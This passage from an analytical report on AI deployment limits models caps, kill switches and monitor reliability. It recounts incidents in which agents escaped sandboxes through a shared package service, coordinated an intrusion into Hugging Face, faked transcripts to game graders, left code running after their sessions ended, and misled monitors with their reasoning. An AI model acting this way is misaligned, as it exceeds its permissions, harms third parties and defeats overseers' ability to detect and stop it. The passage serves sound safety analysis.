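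People with clear authority and a simple button may still fail to stop a system. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which a man fell and became caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. A program would stop the system without this delay, but it would also do so when stopping was dangerous. An abrupt halt can injure people on an escalator, and stopping an agent halfway through a database repair could leave the records unusable. The stop may need to follow a set sequence, such as blocking new tasks, finishing or reversing the current one, and then revoking access.

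### When people rush to beat the stop

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market. Trading would pause for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 percent, and end for the day if it moved 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent, then reached 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

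The circuit breaker may have sped up the selling. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before they lose the chance, and their sales push the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Share prices were also falling for other reasons, including worries about China's economy and currency, so the two days do not show how much the circuit breaker contributed.

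The small gap between the thresholds probably made the problem worse. US exchanges pause trading after falls of 7 and 13 percent and close after 20 percent. In March 2020 the US market reached the first threshold on four days and never reached the second. The comparison is loose because the two markets have different investors and rules.

An attacker who knows the threshold can also avoid triggering a stop. If fraudsters learn that the refund agent stops at 10 large refunds an hour, they could keep the count at nine. The five refunds above the normal number could cost the retailer up to $1,000 an hour until the daily cap ended the payments. Keeping the threshold secret would help, but an attacker may discover it by trial and error, so the retailer still needs the cap.

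### Gradual drift and harm in one step

Nagaraj and Lee calculate when a stop can work against an agent that drifts towards a limit while monitors check it at intervals. The condition is:

detection time + reaction time < escape time

Reaction time covers both decision and execution. Escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift. In their example, a trading agent is 2 units below its limit on borrowing and drifts by 0.1 units a second, so it escapes after 20 seconds. The expected detection time is:

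E[D] = Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α) / I)

Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated rate of false alarms, and I measures how much information each check provides about whether something has gone wrong. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, α = 0.001 and I = 0.2, detection takes about 3.5 seconds. Reaction takes another 0.05 seconds, so the system stops in time. If the monitors check only every 30 seconds, detection takes about 17 minutes, which is far too late. The longest workable interval between checks is about 0.57 seconds.

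On the usual reading of such formulas, α = 0.001 allows a false alarm every 1,000 checks, or every 100 seconds here, which no trading desk would tolerate. Detection time grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so allowing just one false alarm per year of trading, at 6.5 hours a day, raises detection time to about 9 seconds, which is still fast enough. But if each check then provided only a quarter as much information, detection would take about 36 seconds and the stop would fail.

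Adding monitors helps less if they share errors. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of N monitors is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance by 40 percent, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than half. Some drifts are also invisible to every monitor. If the monitors count a coding agent's deletions but do not record what it deletes, they will not detect a change from deleting scratch files to deleting the main code at the same rate.

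These results assume that the agent's risk changes smoothly, with normally distributed noise, and that a fault shows up only as a drift. They also assume that the stop ends the drift completely. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that real stops have delays and uncertain effects, so the range of safe deployments is smaller than the model suggests.

Their second result concerns irreversible harm that the agent completes in one step, such as sending a wire transfer. If such acts occur at an average rate of λ per day, the probability of at least one in T days is:

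P = 1 − e^(−λT)

With λ = 0.001, the probability over a year is about 31 percent, regardless of how many monitors the operator adds or where it sets the threshold. Removing permissions can reduce λ. Halving λ would cut the probability to about 17 percent.

This result follows almost directly from the assumptions that the harmful act takes no time, that its rate depends only on the affordances available to the agent, and that the operator cannot change that rate during the run. The last assumption is too strong for a stop that switches the agent off, because an agent that is not running cannot send a transfer. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the operator learns of the act only when it happens. That is true of harm without warning, but a compromised agent might spend an hour probing the payment system first. If 60 percent of harmful acts had such a warning and the operator stopped three quarters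 of those in time, λ would fall by 45 percent.

The formula also gives only the probability of at least one harmful act, and a stop can still prevent repeats. At Knight, a stop one minute after the first wrong trade would have prevented most of the other 4 million. If a harmful act takes longer than detection and reaction together, a stop can prevent even the first one. A 24-hour hold on refunds allows time for this, which is why Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention.

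### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. They did so days after OpenAI announced that one of its models had gone rogue during a security test (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

The text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system and offer it to others. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. Any of these would count:

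- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

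After determining that such an incident has occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

The damage trigger is late for a kill condition because it permits an order only after 10 people have died or $100 million has been lost. At Knight's average rate, losing $100 million would take about 10 minutes. The other triggers require no damage, so they could lead to an earlier stop, but only if someone detects concealment or an unintended goal. The companies would still need their own automatic limits to contain fast losses.

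The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out this exemption in its account of the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. The draft bill dates from 13 July, before either company had disclosed the break-in. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the exemption ends once a model escapes. A clearer rule would cover any harm outside the test environment.

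The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a system after a shutdown. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

The bill is still in committee. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a legislative tracking page, lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

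## When the limited system can attack its limits

A cap makes the probability of harm matter less, but it makes the reliability of the cap matter more. Let L be the largest possible loss while the cap holds, M the largest possible loss without it, and q the limit failure probability. The loss is at most L with probability 1 − q and at most M with probability q, so:

E[X] ≤ (1 − q) × L + q × M ≤ L + qM

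The AI system that could cause a loss of $10 billion (M) has a cap of $1 million (L). If the probability that the cap fails (q) is 1 in 1,000, the bound on the expected loss is $11 million, and $10 million of that comes from the chance of failure. The cap contributes more to the bound than the chance of failure only if qM is smaller than L, so q has to be below 1 in 10,000. Failure here includes any breach of the four conditions for a valid cap, such as an overlooked channel of harm.

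In general, the cap dominates the bound only if q is below L/M. For the refund agent, a daily cap of $10,000 replaces a possible loss of $200,000, so the cap dominates if it fails on fewer than 1 day in 20. Almost any working payment system achieves that. A cap that is smaller relative to the possible loss has to be more reliable, and lowering an unreliable cap barely reduces the bound. With q at 1 in 1,000, lowering the $1 million cap to $100,000 reduces the bound only from $11 million to $10.1 million. Making the original cap fail half as often reduces it to $6 million.

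The bound is pessimistic because it allows for a system that always does as much harm as it can. If the system attempts harm with probability p, the expected loss is at most p × (L + qM), where q is now the chance that the limit fails during such an attempt. That chance can be much higher than in an ordinary deployment. Suppose the system attacks its limit in 1 deployment in 1,000, and the limit fails in half of those deployments but in only 1 in a million ordinary ones. The chance of a successful attack is 1 in 2,000, which adds $5 million to the expected loss. An analyst who multiplied the attack rate by the ordinary failure rate would get a chance of 1 in a billion, which adds only $10.

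### An opponent that searches for flaws

By the rule of three, supporting the claim that q is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Such trials would be informative for a worn brake cable, because cables fail at a fairly steady rate. They would be less informative for software, because a flaw may never matter in ordinary use, but an opponent can keep trying until it finds the flaw.

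Suppose each attempt to get past a limit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but if 1,200 agents make 100 independent attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. If the agents share what they find, they can all use the method that worked.

Past incidents are a poor guide to q. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated security incidents involving agents and measured how often each replication ended in harm. Root causes explained only 18 percent of the variance in that rate, while differences between replications explained 75 percent. A deployer who knows why a limit failed elsewhere therefore knows little about how often the same weakness will lead to harm.

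The record of attacks is also biased. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, most recorded incidents come from attackers who avoid the most damaging targets. An attacker who wants to bring down a whole system leaves no record until they succeed, so collecting more incidents does not correct the bias.

Short tests can mislead too. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studied populations of AI agents under pressure from adversaries. In four runs at one level of pressure, the adversaries captured no population within 20 rounds, but they did capture some when the runs lasted 60 rounds. Four runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a short test that finds no failures may have ended too early.

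Improving one limit can also change what an attacker targets. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between harms that monitoring can catch and irreversible harms that it cannot. Better detection makes the first kind less rewarding, so the attacker moves effort to the second. For example, if the retailer became very good at catching wrongful refunds, a criminal might copy customer files instead. This result depends on the assumption that total effort is fixed, and a real attacker might give up instead.

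### When one attack changes every factor

A single attack can worsen every factor in the expected-harm formula at once. Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative figures show how quickly the effects build up:

| Factor | Ordinary session | Session under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% | 19 times |
| Share of the harm that nobody repairs | 15% | 75% | 5 times |
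| Reach | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 times |

Together, these changes make the expected harm in an attacked session about 240 times as large as in a session without an attack. Only 3 percent of sessions are attacks, but on these figures they account for about 88 percent of the expected harm. An analyst who averaged each factor over all sessions and then multiplied the averages would get less than a quarter of the true expected harm.

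The gap is smaller in the full simulation, which also includes irreversible payments that can occur in any session. Nagaraj and Lee find that the true expected loss there is 2.1 times the independent estimate. Attacks make up 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions, and 1 session in 1,000 loses more than about $373,000, which is 210 times the average loss.

An attack can also make the limits more likely to fail. An intruder with an administrator's password might raise the payment cap, delete the backups and silence the alarm. The deployer would then lose a permission limit, the ability to reverse the damage and a kill condition because of a single intrusion.

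### Removing an ability or weakening access to it

Nagaraj and Lee's last chapter concerns attackers whose capability grows over time. They distinguish between removing a dangerous ability and making it harder to use. The rate of irreversible harm is:

Λ = (1 − χ) × Λ₀ × a × e^(−θP)

Here a is the attacker's capability and Λ₀ is the rate of harm per unit of capability without any prevention. χ is 1 if the deployer has removed the ability altogether and 0 otherwise. P is the amount of work done to weaken access, and θ is how effective each unit of that work is.

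If the refund agent has no way to send bank transfers, χ is 1 for transfers and the rate is zero, however capable the attacker becomes. If the agent can send transfers, but a filter and an approval step cut the rate by 95 percent (θP = 3), an attacker 20 times as capable would bring the rate back to what it was without those controls. If capability doubles every year, this takes a little over four years. To keep the rate constant, the deployer would have to strengthen the controls enough each year to offset the doubling.

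Detection also has to keep up with the attacker's capability. If capability grows at rate g and the deployer discounts future costs at rate r, the total cost of detection is proportional to 1/(r − g). With a discount rate of 10 percent, growth of 9 percent makes detection ten times as expensive as no growth, while the cost of removing the ability stays the same. If capability grows faster than the discount rate, as AI capabilities probably do now, the total is infinite. No technology grows at a constant rate forever, so the formula is more useful as a warning about the trend than as a forecast of costs. Nagaraj and Lee also caution that detection is for containing reversible harm, while removal is for preventing irreversible harm.

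A deployer cannot always remove access. A refund agent, for example, needs its payment tool. More capable attackers also find new routes to harm. In the model, restricting access stops helping once attackers are capable enough to open new routes faster than the deployer closes them.

A restriction that only makes an ability harder to use is also easy to mistake for one that removes it. For example, blocking an agent's direct connection to the internet removes its access only if nothing else it can reach is connected.

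### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI made this mistake in July 2026 while running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had relied on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet. It had switched off its filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. The agents needed to install software packages, which they got through an internal service that could fetch files from outside. Many test runs used the same login for this service, so it connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The service also gave them an indirect route to the internet.

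| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
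| 5 July | After the service fails, responders discover the intrusion and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and begins containment |

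The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, about five a minute. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, so a limit that protected only OpenAI's customers would have appeared to work.

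The alert of 27 June led responders to investigate, and they found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The failure was in letting the test continue. Agents kept using the service for about another week, until it failed and responders took it offline on 5 July. Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. This is a better default because staff are now expected to stop the activity when they are unsure.

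The resumption on 7 July is an example of weakening access instead of removing it. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, removed the shared login from new test runs and restricted what agents could request. But the agents could still use the package service, which could still reach the internet. After about a day, agents got through the new protection by another route. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then went through the package service. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment.

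METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Treating each agent as an independent chance of failure would have been a serious mistake, because over 90 percent of those already active on the message board joined.

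The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned. The probability that the limit would fail therefore depended on the task, the running time and the sandbox. A tester who tried the same sandbox with short, solvable tasks would probably have judged it much safer.

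Earlier failures may also have taught the main internal research model involved to look for more. It trained while agents could use the unintended message board and internet connection. OpenAI found that the model tried to probe infrastructure outside the task more often during part of its training, sometimes because the attempts earned a reward. A limit that fails unnoticed in training can therefore make later limits more likely to fail.

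Some agents also interfered with the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. These changes were small tests aimed at the automated grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but METR's finding means that deployers should not rely on logs an agent can alter when they estimate how much harm they could detect and repair.

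### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the limit was missing from the start. They occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

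| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
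| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated third-party systems | The model recognised that a target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's system, collected passwords and read one person's data | The model used up its token budget |

For Opus 4.7, the table describes the most aggressive of the four runs. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to coordinate with other agents or conceal their actions. In two of the incidents, a limit on time or computation ended the run without relying on the model's judgement. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented the command to do so from working.

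Telling the model that it had no internet access may have made matters worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated only about 1 percent of it as real. A false description of a limit can therefore give a system a reason to dismiss signs that the limit has failed.

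Anthropic also tested how well a written instruction works as a limit. It added a reminder to stay within the task at points where Mythos 5 was about to do harm. The model stopped in 90 percent of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since reading it. An instruction at the start of a run that lasts many hours might have even less effect.

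Counting such incidents is difficult. In its first report, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, including one from January that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The first count works out to one incident in 47,000 runs, but this rate mixes the chance that the environment was open with the chance that a model misused it, and one partner had built all the environments involved. The count also leaves out the UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

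### Other reasons a limit can give false comfort

A limit on what an agent does may not cover what it persuades others to do. According to METR, some of OpenAI's agents pressed others that were near the end of their budgets to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tests but help the group. An agent can also persuade its monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, the monitor flagged about half.

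Stopping an agent also does not stop the code it has left behind. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 outside machines after the model published it. Some of OpenAI's agents set up programs to send information to the other agents after their own runs had finished. A deployer who counts only what an agent does while it is running would leave out what this code does.

Permitted actions can add up to harm. Suppose a company allows at most one harm per 20 actions in any run. If an agent takes 19 harmless actions and then a harmful one in half of its runs, every run stays within the limit, but half of them end in harm. *G-CARB* (2026) proves a general version of this and recommends measuring harm over the whole run instead. It also proves that a check that gives a harmful history and a harmless one the same score must allow or stop them equally often. For example, if a customer changes their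 bank details and then requests a refund, a check that looks only at the refund cannot tell whether a fraudster has taken over the account. Delaying refunds after any change of bank details would at least give staff time to find out.

Testing each danger separately can also miss failures. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) placed four kinds of hazard in the environments of agents built on 16 models. The reductions in task completion from each hazard alone added up to 67.3 percentage points, but all four together reduced it by only 38.2 points, probably because they often disrupted the same tasks. However, 18.9 percent of the kinds of failure seen with all four hazards had not appeared with any single one.

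A limit can also become unreliable without changing. OpenAI chose its original network controls to balance security and usefulness, given the threats it knew about at the time. If agents make 10,000 attempts to break out of a sandbox, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If the next model is ten times as likely to succeed at each attempt, that chance rises to 63 percent, and a record of safe operation with the older model would not reveal the increase.

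Finally, people may take more risk because they trust a limit, as banks did to a small extent under the leverage ratio. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests without the usual cyber safeguards. This was a reasonable way to measure a model's abilities, but acceptable only as long as the isolation held. Suppose a cap of $1 million fails with probability 1 in 20,000 and the uncapped loss is $10 billion, so the bound on expected loss is $1.5 million. If the deployer feels safe enough to connect the system to assets worth $40 billion, the bound doubles to $3 million, even though the cap is as strict and reliable as before.

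The temptation is stronger if other people would bear the loss. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, firms whose failures can spread to each other invest too little in prevention. The shortfall grows with how far a firm's failure could spread. OpenAI had to rebuild some of its systems, and Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion caused by a test it was not running.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

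One response to these problems is to use several limits, so that an attacker has to defeat them all. If two limits each fail in 1 attack in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 attack in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw defeats both, they both fail in about 1 attack in 900. Adding a third limit with the same flaw reduces this only to about 1 in 1,000, so eliminating the shared flaw would help more.

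The package service was a shared flaw of this kind because it connected the sandboxes to each other and gave agents a way past the network controls. OpenAI now says that each security objective needs several independent controls covering prevention, detection and mitigation. It is isolating risky test runs both at the sandbox and at the wider cluster of computers. It is also trying to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network restrictions.

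Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how layers can cover for each other. It applied three safeguards to records of the incidents that it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against cyber misuse | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
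| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

The misuse filters performed best, but they would have blocked these tests from the start because the instructions described an attack. The other two safeguards failed on different incidents, so using both would have protected a deployer better. Their failures also show why it helps to give monitors different information. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the transcript monitor, and that monitor caught the internal research model only because the model wrote down the harm it had identified. One monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions could catch both models.

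Layers need repeated testing because software and network settings change. If a change opens a gap at a random time, a weekly test finds it after an average of three and a half days, and an hourly test after 30 minutes. In the OpenAI incident, about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first commands on Hugging Face's systems, so a weekly test could easily have come too late. Anthropic's January incident came to light only in August. Regular attempts to reach a public website from the test environment would probably have revealed at least the simpler misconfigurations.

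Such tests find only the flaws the tester can find. OpenAI is therefore developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments. This gives the defenders a tester of roughly the right ability, but the test also needs limits, because it could otherwise cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent.

### Models that attack their limits less often

Developers can also make systems less likely to attack their limits. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses in its products than with the simpler instructions it uses for evaluations. OpenAI also reports that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded runs it tested.

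These results are preliminary and concern a danger that OpenAI already knew about. They suggest that customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way, but a hundredfold reduction in the behaviour may not reduce the harm a hundredfold. If the same reduction applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would remain, and one of them could still find a password and share it. But so few agents might never have organised an attack.

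Warnings can also reduce harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that harm fell for all five models tested when a note after each tool's output described the hazard and its consequence. This suits risks that the deployer can describe in advance, but it would not have helped against a flaw in the package service that nobody knew about.

Newer models also seem to stay within limits more often. In Anthropic's simulated sandbox tests, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

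However, the result depends heavily on the scenario. In simulated versions of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of runs, down from 82 percent for Mythos 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The models that caused harm in these simulations also wrote, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems.

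When the possible loss is large enough, the limit needs to be reliable even if the system rarely tries to get past it. Suppose a system that could cause a $10 billion loss tries to get past its limit in 3 percent of deployments, and the limit fails against 1 attempt in 100. The chance of the full loss is then about 1 in 3,300, which adds $3 million to the expected loss. Reducing that to $1 million would require a limit that fails against at most 1 attempt in 300.

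## Combining probabilities and limits in one decision

The retailer's head of operations now wants the refund agent to serve every customer, which would increase its load from 1,000 sessions a day to 10,000. The agent could still refund at most $200 per session, and the payment system would stop it after $20,000 in refunds in a day. It could send money only to the card that paid for the order, so it could make no external transfers. The agent would still save the retailer $2 per session, or $20,000 a day.

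### The worst day and the average day

With only the $200 limit, the agent could lose $2 million in a day. The daily cap brings this down to $20,000, or $40,000 if staff take two days to notice a problem. The $40,000 figure holds only if the cap applies to every 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, an attack that starts at 11 pm and runs for 48 hours falls on three calendar dates and could take $60,000.

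The average loss depends on how often the agent fails. If 0.1 percent of 10,000 daily sessions end in a wrongful refund of the full $200, and the retailer recovers none of it, the ten failures cost $2,000 a day.

The retailer could also have staff approve refunds before the money leaves. If 3 percent of sessions need approval, at $5 each, this costs 300 × $5, or $1,500 a day. Suppose these 300 sessions include every refund, and staff catch 80 percent of the wrongful ones. The expected loss then falls to $400:

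| Limits in place | Average day | Day on which every session goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per session | +$18,000 | −$1,980,000 |
| The same, with the daily cap | +$18,000 | $0 |
| The same, with the daily cap and approval | +$18,100 | −$1,500 |

The daily cap hardly changes the average day, but it removes nearly all the loss on the worst one. Approval adds only $100 to the average day. It makes the worst day slightly worse, because the retailer pays for the reviews even if they catch nothing. Staff should stop reviewing once payments reach the cap. If all 10,000 sessions requested a refund, reviewing every request would cost $50,000, which is more than the agent could lose under the cap.

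These figures cover only refunds. The agent can open one customer file per session, so it could still disclose 10,000 files a day.

### What each limit costs

The daily cap delays no honest customers until ordinary refunds reach it. Suppose refunds total $14,000 on an average day and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,000. A $20,000 cap would keep some honest customers waiting on about eight days a year, a $17,000 cap on 58 days a year, and a $23,000 cap on about one day every two years. To choose between these caps, the retailer has to forecast ordinary refunds. It sees about 300 of those a day and has far more data on them than on attacks.

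Blocking external transfers is cheap. Customers whose cards have expired need another form of payment, which staff can arrange.

Approval is the most expensive of these limits, but the retailer could get most of the benefit for less. If only 60 of the 300 daily refunds exceed $100, reviewing only those costs $300 and still covers every wrongful refund in the example. Fraudsters who learn the threshold would ask for $100 instead. If ten did so each day, they would take $1,000 and bring the total cost to $1,300, compared with $1,900 for reviewing everything. Reviewing everything would be cheaper only if more than 16 such refunds got through each day.

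OpenAI gave up much more computing power and time for its limits after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, but an extra 20 percent is one sixth of the combined total. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy next, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

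OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If the agents at Hugging Face had been stopped after that hour, they could have taken about 300 actions at their average pace, instead of roughly 17,600. But this reduction depends on the monitoring detecting the attack.

### Where a probability still matters

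The retailer can make some of its choices without knowing how often the agent or its limits fail:

| Choice | Does it need a failure probability? |
|---|---|
| Deploy the agent, considering only refunds | No, because the savings cover the largest possible loss |
| Block external transfers | No, because the agent can do its job without them |
| Set the size of the daily cap | No, but it needs a forecast of ordinary refunds |
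| Pay for approval | Yes, because approval pays only if the agent fails often enough |
| Rely on the daily cap | Yes, because the payment system can fail |
| Decide what to test first | Yes, because the retailer has to compare the possible errors |

Without the daily cap, the retailer would also need to estimate the probability of a session going wrong for the first choice, because the agent would pay for itself only if fewer than 1 percent of sessions went wrong.

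Requiring approval for every refund prevents 80 percent of the expected loss, so it justifies its cost of $1,500 a day only if more than about 0.094 percent of sessions go wrong. The estimated rate, 0.1 percent, is barely above that. If the true rate is 0.05 percent, approval loses a net $700 a day, and if it is 0.2 percent, approval saves a net $1,700. The retailer could check every session for a week. At the estimated rate, it would find about 70 failures, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.08 and 0.12 percent. Within that range, the wrong choice would cost at most a few hundred dollars a day, so a longer test probably isn't worth the effort.

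The reliability of the daily cap matters more. If the payment system fails to enforce the cap on 1 day in 100, this adds at most $20,000 a day to the bound on the expected loss, which is as much as the cap itself. If it fails on 1 day in 10,000, this adds at most $200. A retailer that knows only that the probability of such a failure is between these two values should test the payment system before refining its estimate of the agent's failure rate. The testers should try what an attacker would, such as sending many payments at once or logging in as an administrator.

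Estimates also affect where a deployer applies its limits. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, whose account Constantin reports, the model that escaped was not under this monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Even a limit that works whatever the failure rate gives no protection if the deployer underestimates the risk and leaves it off.

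OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement is broader, but it still relies on OpenAI judging each model's capability correctly. The retailer could avoid this problem by applying the daily cap to every agent and requiring a reason for each exception.

### Harm that the deployer cannot cap

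The daily cap works because every refund goes through a system that the retailer controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives up this kind of control, so the possible loss has no known maximum.

The developer can still argue that the probability of harm is low. It might show that the model lacks a dangerous ability and that further training would not easily add it, or it might argue that equally capable models are already public, so publishing one more changes little. Either argument has to remain true for as long as copies of the model exist.

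Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, but its developer discovers this only after the first year. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can then withdraw it, which limits the total risk to about 1 percent. If the weights are public, the risk over ten years is about 9.6 percent. Publishing the weights can still be worthwhile, since people can study the model and use it without sending their data to a company. But it requires much stronger evidence of safety than releasing a model that the developer can withdraw.

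The harm from dangerous technical advice is hard to cap even if the developer keeps the weights. A chatbot with no tools, passwords or access to anyone's money could still help a stranger make a pathogen. The harm would then occur in a laboratory that the developer cannot see, and the developer could not take back the answer.

A limit on users does not cap this harm the way it caps refunds. Suppose 1,000 people a week ask for such help, and the filters miss 1 request in 100,000. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in a year is about 41 percent. Halving the number of requests lowers this to about 23 percent, but a single answer could still do just as much damage.

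Developers mainly respond with filters, vetting and attempts to break their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes these measures for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic says it cannot guarantee success against "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

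Some developers add safeguards before they have shown that a model is dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This approach does not require a numerical estimate of the danger, but a developer still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

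If a developer cannot argue convincingly that the probability of harm is low, it can refuse to deploy. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Refusing to deploy eliminates the exposure from release, but the developer may still use the model internally, and other companies can still release similar ones.

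### Who sets the limits

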